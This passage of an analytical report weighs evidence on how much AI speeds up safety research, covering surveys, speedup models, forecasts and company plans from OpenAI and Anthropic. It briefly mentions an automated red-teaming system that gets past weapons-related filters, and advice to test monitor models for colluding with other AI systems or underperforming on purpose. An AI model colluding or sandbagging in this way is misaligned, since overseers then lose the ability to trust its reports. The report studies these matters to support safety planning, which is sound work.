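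Africa's 2x is still a substantial gain, comparable to the top of the range that METR's survey respondents reported for the value of their work. But the figure is a guess, and he calls the quantitative evidence for this kind of work "thin". His main evidence on judging research directions is that nobody has claimed to have automated it. Kirgis and colleagues later tested agents on two open questions and found their judgement much weaker than their engineering, which supports him to some extent.

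Africa also describes how he could be wrong. New methods of checking claims about alignment, such as tools that quickly turn a definition into testable predictions, could make framing a question much easier. Models may also be able to reproduce research taste by reasoning and searching through many possibilities. Such changes could come suddenly, so the limit he describes may not hold for long.

### If AI progress speeds itself up

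So far the comparison has been between two fields at a single moment. Their positions would shift if better AI made AI research faster, which in turn produced better AI sooner. Cunningham and colleagues model this loop and ask when it would keep accelerating without any growth in computing power or the number of researchers. For the acceleration to sustain itself, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1:

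return to research × gain in research effort per point of AI capability × gain in capability from better algorithms

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They put the first quantity at about 1, because algorithms have improved about as fast as research inputs have grown. They put the third at about 6.5, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, which gives their threshold of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

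Their estimate that each point has added about 9% comes from spreading the 4x gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The 4x is probably too high, and it describes people's work rather than research as a whole. Under Greenblatt's main formula, a 4x uplift speeds up research by only 2.14x, or about 5% per point.

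They conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seem to be strengthening. The 9% is an average since early 2025, and more recent models may add more per point than earlier ones did. The conclusion is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in pace, because a company can go faster for a time through better tools and more computing power even if the acceleration can't sustain itself.

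Several bottlenecks could limit how much automating research speeds up AI progress. People may remain necessary for some parts of research, experiments may need more computing power than companies have, and good training data may run short. Researchers also face ambiguous goals, and it can take them a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts disagree on whether automation could dramatically speed up AI progress in the coming decade.

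Safety research could fall behind even if the loop did become self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one, with the fastest progress in work that AI systems can easily check, such as software and mathematics. Progress could remain slow in messier fields, and by the forum contributor's scores, the safety areas that are hardest to check, such as alignment theory, would be among the slowest. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a sudden rise in capabilities would leave less time to put safeguards in place. Safety researchers could therefore work much faster and still have less time for each new generation of models.

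### Diminishing returns to more safety work

A company could respond by giving safety research more resources, but each addition may achieve less than the one before. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. In his main scenario, the usual share for safety is 5%, and the speed at which the laboratory learns about safety is

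learning speed = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / usual share)

The first 0.5 represents learning that needs no dedicated computing power, such as studying models already in use. Because of the square root, each added unit of dedicated computing power speeds up learning less than the one before. If the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety, safety's share rises 20-fold, but learning speeds up only about 2.74x. Doubling the speed of learning takes nine times the usual share, or 45% of all computing power.

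Gan chose the numbers behind this curve to illustrate his argument and did not estimate them from data. They are not unreasonable, since people usually run the most useful experiments first, but a different curve would give different results. Under Greenblatt's formula for AI research, for instance, 20 times the computing power with the same researchers would speed up progress by about 3.9x.

Gan treats the productivity of safety research separately from its share of computing power. Doubling productivity would double the speed of learning at any share, so AI that actually made safety work twice as productive would achieve as much as raising the safety share from 5% to 45%. In his scenario, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety would need at least 17.2 months to learn enough to keep the most advanced model's risk under a set limit, or at least 8.6 months with doubled productivity.

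He holds this productivity constant as models improve, so the scenario leaves out the possibility that better AI makes safety research easier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that current models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan sees this as a reason for optimism but not as something a regulator could rely on, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Timing researchers would not measure this, since a team can finish twice as many projects without making a model twice as safe.

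## Do plans that count on automated safety research run ahead of the measured gains?

AI companies, researchers and funders have to plan now, although nobody has measured how much AI speeds up safety research. Some plans depend on what AI systems can already do, and today's measurements can contradict them. Others depend on what people expect AI systems to do in a year or two, and measurements from 2026 can make those forecasts look more or less likely but can't refute them.

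### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI said it would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that system's work and align AI systems much more capable than people. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike would lead a new team, which aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far.

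OpenAI offered little evidence that this was feasible. It said that some ideas had shown promise in preliminary experiments, that ways of measuring progress were improving, and that researchers could study many of the problems on existing models. It cited no measurement of how much AI helped researchers.

OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received close to the promised amount. Executives routinely refused its requests for extra processors. One source said nobody had told the team whether the pledge meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

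Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have covered a smaller share of the company's computing power each year, because it applied only to what the company had secured by July 2023. If the total had tripled annually, the growth rate Kwa uses, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been less than 1% of the total three years later.

OpenAI's team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Anthropic's agents did well on the same kind of problem in 2026, although other agents failed on open questions. So OpenAI's forecast for July 2027 could still turn out partly right. The plan ended because OpenAI withheld resources and the team's leaders left, not because AI gave researchers too little help.

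### OpenAI's automated AI researcher

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines of September 2026 for an AI system comparable to a research intern and March 2028 for a more capable automated researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company's own measurements show that it has met the September goal. It defines the intern as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 system would work under human supervision on deep learning and alignment.

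Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how heavily its staff use agents. By mid-August 2026, the median person in the research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. That ratio doesn't measure speedup, because an agent can run for eight hours and produce something a person could have written in one hour, or nothing useful. Researchers also ran more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown significantly over that period. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these figures suggest.

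Its figures on completed tasks are more informative about the 2028 target. Agents' success rate rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of the text agents produced, though this is weak evidence about their ability to plan, since a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. But people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

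OpenAI therefore has about 18 months to get from delegated tasks to research that people only supervise. The published data don't rule this out, but they don't show that the company is on schedule either, because OpenAI gives no test for whether a system counts as an automated researcher. OpenAI also says it can't assume alignment will keep pace with capabilities.

### Anthropic's goals

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its AI systems could, as soon as early 2027, fully automate or "otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams, including AI research teams. Anthropic treats this as a risk to prepare for and expects to have finished most of its current safeguards by then. These include a system that investigates attacks with little or no human help, and AI analysis of records of the company's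 own development work.

The latest measurements show that AI research is well short of full automation. Claude led only 26% of the work Anthropic measured in August. METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, which might already count as "dramatic acceleration", depending on what Anthropic means by the phrase.

One of Anthropic's plans to automate safety work has already succeeded, in red-teaming, where people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in February 2026 the company aimed to have, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of getting past the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to find flaws at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic was only moderately confident that it would succeed, but it finished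 in October. Its automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounty.

Those times don't give a speedup factor, because many people took part in the bounty, probably for only part of its duration, and Anthropic doesn't report how long its staff spent building the automated system. Anthropic also judged its own result and hasn't yet published the details. Even so, it met a deadline and passed a test that it had set in advance. As in its experiments with alignment agents, each attempt had a clear result, in this case whether it got past the filter, so the system could learn quickly from failure.

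Anthropic's plans for alignment research are less specific. In its summary of the August study of ten alignment failures, Anthropic says that automating such work becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety research has to keep pace. Based on the study, it thinks that automated alignment training could become practical "in the near term" and that it may one day want Claude to align its stronger successors directly.

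The summary describes the best training data Claude wrote for an early version of Opus 4.8 as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than Anthropic's production procedure. That figure appears to refer to the amount of training data, not researchers' time. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. In October, it retired the only dated alignment goal in its public roadmap while it considers which goals would work best. The roadmap therefore gives a date when AI might automate research in general, but no date for automating alignment research.

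### Advice to researchers and funders

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (April 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research distinguishes between pipeline automation, in which AI carries out a process that people have designed, and research automation, in which AI also comes up with the ideas. He thought people could already automate many safety pipelines, but was much more sceptical that the models of the time could do research themselves.

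Hobbhahn advised teams to build pipelines that could use any new model on the day it appeared. For example, a team that wants a new model to monitor other AI systems for dangerous actions could prepare tests in advance to check whether it colludes with other systems or deliberately underperforms. If the model passes, the team can use it immediately, and each generation of AI can help make the next one safer.

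He names no deadline and no required speedup. His evidence includes earlier papers in which language models wrote evaluation questions and attacked other models. Tools such as Petri have since supported his view of pipelines, although nobody has measured how much time they save. He expected research automation to progress from well-defined projects of half an hour to well-defined ones of four hours, then to loosely defined projects of a day or more, and finally to projects lasting months. Judging by OpenAI's data and the two rejected papers, agents are now between the four-hour and day-long projects.

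Africa's advice to funders goes further. In March 2026, he argued that the field should stop funding people mainly to carry out specified technical work, because AI would do almost all of it within 6 to 12 months. He would spend the money on researchers with good judgement and on tools that let them direct much more work. His main evidence was METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. He used 14.5 hours for the best models, though he thought this was probably too high.

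If the horizon doubled every 129 days, he expected it to reach four to five days by April 2027. He seems to have counted 24-hour days, but METR's horizons measure working time. Three doublings of 14.5 hours give 116 hours, which is nearly five full days but more than fourteen eight-hour workdays, so his trend implies much longer tasks than his wording suggests. These are still mainly software tasks, and models would fail at them half the time.

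The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for two projects, which supports Africa's forecast of nearly complete automation. But OpenAI's researchers still had to step in on most tasks of four to eight hours, and teams at AISI and Goodfire found that checking agents' work took a lot of human time. By autumn 2026, the earliest part of Africa's forecast window had passed without this happening.

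| Plan or advice | What AI must be able to do | By when | Evidence offered | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment | Work as a roughly human-level alignment researcher | July 2027 | Preliminary experiments | Forecast |
| OpenAI's automated researcher | Research AI and alignment under supervision | March 2028 | Use of agents and task success | Forecast |
| Anthropic's expectation for AI research | Replace or greatly speed up top teams | Plausible from early 2027 | None in the roadmap | Forecast |
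| Anthropic's automated red-teaming | Match all bug-bounty participants | January 2027, met in October 2026 | An untested technical plan | Forecast, since met |
| Anthropic's automated alignment training | Reduce known failures in production models | "Near term" | Its August 2026 study | Current results and forecast |
| Hobbhahn's pipelines | Carry out processes that people designed | From April 2025 | Earlier automated tests and attacks | Current ability |
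| Africa's funding advice | Do nearly all specified technical work | September 2026 to March 2027 | Time horizons and coding benchmarks | Short forecast |

None of these people or companies says what speedup their plan requires, so the plans can't be compared directly with the 1.4x to 2x gain in value that METR's survey respondents reported. But for the two plans that rely on current or nearly current abilities, the measured gains support building pipelines and suggest that Africa's forecast was somewhat too fast.

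### How AI Futures extrapolates the speedup

Most of the other plans depend on continued growth, which AI Futures, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, tried to quantify in August 2026. It wanted to predict when a company would have an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, put the current coding speedup at AI companies at 2x, assumed that the amount above 1x doubles every five months, and put the speedup that corresponds to an Automated Coder at 20x.

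If S₀ is today's speedup and d is the doubling time in months, the speedup after t months is

S = 1 + (S₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Today's speedup is 2x, which is 1 more than the 1x of unassisted work. This excess doubles every five months, so the speedup reaches 5x after ten months, 17x after twenty, and 20x after about 21, in roughly May 2028. AI Futures also has a fuller model, in which growth accelerates as AI takes over more kinds of coding task and an Automated Coder corresponds to about 32x.

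Kokotajlo's starting value of 2x is a compromise between very different estimates. METR's second trial gave 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considers too low. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound. Estimates by Anthropic's staff for Mythos Preview had a geometric mean of 4x. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for all AI research labour, and Kokotajlo presumes the figure for coding alone is higher.

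Kokotajlo's evidence for the doubling time is two Anthropic surveys. In September 2025, heavy users of Claude Code reported a median speedup of 1.25x. The second survey, about seven months later, gave the 4x figure for Mythos Preview. The excess over 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend in Anthropic's models, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because other forecasters he respects thought growth was slower.

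The surveys are a weak basis for a trend. One figure is a median for about 30 heavy users, the other is a geometric mean for about 130 staff, and both are self-reported. AI Futures argues that a bias would matter only if it had grown over time, which is true if people always overstate the speedup above 1x by the same proportion. But when a speedup is close to 1x, a small error in the starting value greatly changes the growth rate. Anthropic's larger survey in August 2025 gave a mean of 1.5x, and starting from that figure lengthens the uncorrected doubling time from two months to about three.

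### Testing the trend

The same calculation gives very different results when applied to other estimates of how much AI helps.

| Source of the estimates | Change in speedup | Implied doubling time of the excess |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic surveys, September 2025 to April 2026 | 1.25x to 4x | 2 months, or 3.5 after correction |
| Greenblatt's estimates for engineering, January to April 2026 | 1.4x to 1.6x | About 5 months |
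| METR's survey, recalled for March 2025 and reported for March 2026 | 1.3x to 2x | About 7 months |
| Anthropic staff, recalled for August 2024 and reported for August 2025 | 1.2x to 1.5x | About 9 months |
| METR's survey, reported for March 2026 and forecast for March 2027 | 2x to 2.5x | About 20 months |

These figures measure different things. METR asked about the value of people's work, Greenblatt estimated engineering speed, and Anthropic asked about productivity in general. Greenblatt's estimates fit Kokotajlo's best. Extending Greenblatt's April estimate of 1.6x at a five-month doubling time gives about 2x in August, the starting value Kokotajlo chose. But Greenblatt's views helped persuade Kokotajlo to choose five months, so the match adds little evidence.

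The doubling time affects the forecast much more than the starting value does. The table shows how many months it would take to reach 20x under different assumptions.

| Speedup today | Excess doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 22 | 31 | 62 |
| 1.5x | 18 | 26 | 52 |
| 2x | 15 | 21 | 42 |
| 4x | 9 | 13 | 27 |

If Kokotajlo has overstated today's gain above 1x by a factor of two, a 20x speedup would come one doubling time later, or five months. If the doubling time is ten months instead of five, it would come 21 months later. Even if today's speedup were only 1.04x, a five-month doubling time would bring it to 20x in a little under four years. If growth is exponential, the date therefore depends more on the doubling time than on whether the current speedup is 1.5x or 2x. Nobody has enough comparable measurements to show that growth is exponential,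 because each series has only two points, which a straight line fits equally well.

It's also unclear how much a coding speedup would help safety researchers. For a researcher who spent half the day coding before AI, Kwa's simplest formula turns a 5x coding speedup into a value uplift of about 2.2x, and a 17x speedup into about 4.1x. Twenty months of growth at Kokotajlo's rate would therefore give safety researchers a gain of something like 4x rather than 17x, unless AI also got better at choosing questions and checking results.

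In a related objection, a reader of the forecast doubted that any speedup in people's work, however large, could show that AI can work without them. If every task still needs one human decision, a team that finishes twenty times as much with AI would finish nothing after its engineers left. Evidence that agents complete long tasks alone would be more relevant, but OpenAI's data on interventions show that they often don't.

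AI Futures also extrapolated from METR's time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and got similar dates for the Automated Coder. The agreement is modestly reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. One of them, Brendan, put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60%, below the model's 70%, because he thought the model was overconfident. All these forecasts also assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically possible, but OpenAI's training pause in the summer of 2026 shows that they may not.

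### How well forecasters have done

Forecasters have erred in both directions. AI Futures found that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the pace predicted in its *AI 2027* scenario. It has since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping with research when the scenario began. Eli Lifland, a member of the group, had expected a superhuman coder in 2030 when the group's earlier model gave December 2028, and he now thinks his later date looks more accurate. Outside experts were also far too optimistic about METR's first trial.

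Other forecasts were too cautious. Africa tentatively expected AI to automate well-defined theoretical work 6 to 12 months later than machine-learning experiments, partly because of results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. The best model had then solved 37.5% of the hardest tier, and about six months later Epoch AI declared that tier saturated. Computers can check the answers to these problems, so they are easier to automate than alignment theory, but progress was still much faster than his predicted gap would suggest. AI Futures also cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. If the result holds up, AI may learn to judge research directions sooner than Africa expects.

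A survey published by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025 shows how uncertain people were about faster research. It asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on general prediction questions, whether AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The survey measured progress by effective compute, the extra computing power that older methods would have needed to match a newer model.

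The specialists' median probability for this threefold acceleration was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. On the assumption that AI systems outperform people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. Neither group expected to learn much from superhuman results on day-long tasks, because many already expected AI to reach that level by 2027.

A two-year period that ends before 2029 must begin by the start of 2027. METR has since estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress roughly doubled from October 2025. This makes the superforecasters' 8% look low but doesn't show they were wrong, because the estimate covers one company, uses a different measure and is still below 3x. METR also calls the survey results only suggestive, because the sample was small and answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

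### The case that plans outrun the evidence

People who think the plans go too far can accept that AI makes coding much faster and still object that the most ambitious plans depend on the parts of research where the evidence of a gain is weakest. OpenAI's 2028 system would have to carry out research that people only supervise, yet agents given open questions gave up on good ideas too early. Anthropic's agents did well on alignment failures that researchers already knew how to measure, but nobody has shown a comparable result for failures without a good test.

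*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay by an alignment researcher, argues that alignment needs many rounds of experiments to find ways of turning more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to instructions, rather than one clever idea that an automated researcher could supply. AI can help with these experiments but "will not be a magic bullet". The researcher also argues that people working on alignment can't wait for AI to solve it, because companies will meanwhile keep using AI in higher-stakes settings, including AI research itself.

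Mistaken plans may also be hard to reverse. If funders stop paying people to run experiments and agents turn out to need supervision for another five years, the field will have fewer people able to supervise them. Researchers often learn judgement by running experiments, so cutting that work could leave fewer of the senior people Africa wants to fund. Superalignment is another warning, since OpenAI's plan depended on computing power that the team reportedly never received.

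This argument is weaker where it treats a lack of measurements as evidence that gains are small. Safety researchers could be gaining more than the figures for technical workers suggest.

### The case that plans lag behind it

People who think safety plans are too timid can point to Anthropic's red-teaming goal, which the company met almost three months early. Anthropic's alignment agents were also cheap to run and outscored experienced researchers' proposals. Yet safety work received only about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in the week it sampled.

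Organisations outside the large companies may be further behind. OpenAI found that its median researcher now uses $600 worth of AI a day, and its 90th-percentile user more than $7,000 worth. At public prices, using $600 worth on each of 250 working days would cost $150,000 a year, so a safety group that budgets for a few subscriptions can't work in the same way.

Useful tools also take time to build. In a discussion of Hobbhahn's essay, a reader who was raising money to automate safety research said the main obstacle was the software around the models, not the models themselves. The reader thought this software could take more than two years to set up and that a lack of funding had discouraged people from trying. If so, groups that wait for better measurements before starting will not be ready when better models arrive.

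Companies can't assume that spare resources will go to safety work by default, either. When OpenAI restricted experiments with its Astra model in August 2026, the computing power used for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2% in a week, but researchers' increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the replacement work concerned safety. The episode suggests that restricting risky experiments mostly redirects computing power, so managers would have to assign it to safety research deliberately.

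This case is strongest for work whose results can be clearly scored. It doesn't show that agents can choose good alignment questions, and more computing power would help little when researchers don't yet know what to test.

### The case for planning on forecasts

Assuming that today's speedup will stay the same for three years is also a forecast, and probably a bad one. Some preparations take so long that people have to begin before the evidence is available. Hobbhahn's examples are physical security, an organisation's habits, and internal agreement to use scarce computing power for safety. AI may speed these up very little, even if it transforms coding. He thinks a period of three months to three years could largely determine whether AI turns out well, and starting these preparations then would be too late.

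Even an 8% or 20% chance of a threefold acceleration is enough to justify preparing tests, monitoring tools and well-defined research projects that agents could take over. These would still be useful if progress were slow, because human researchers could use them too.

The argument is weaker for decisions that help only if the forecast is right. A team that builds a pipeline too early loses some engineering time, and Hobbhahn expects more capable systems to make most such work obsolete anyway. A funder who stops supporting experimental work too early may lose people who don't come back. Hobbhahn suggests a more cautious way to fund automation, in which a funder gives a small organisation $2.5 million, including $400,000 for a final series of experiments, each about twice as expensive as the last. If the safety results improved reliably with more computing power, the funder would pay for larger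 runs. If not, the organisation would close or try again on a similar budget.

By this standard, Anthropic's red-teaming goal was a good plan based on a forecast, because it had a date and a test the company could fail. OpenAI's 2028 target has a date but no published test. Africa's forecast is specific enough to check by March 2027, so a funder who finds it plausible could keep paying for experimental work until agents regularly finish multi-day projects without help.
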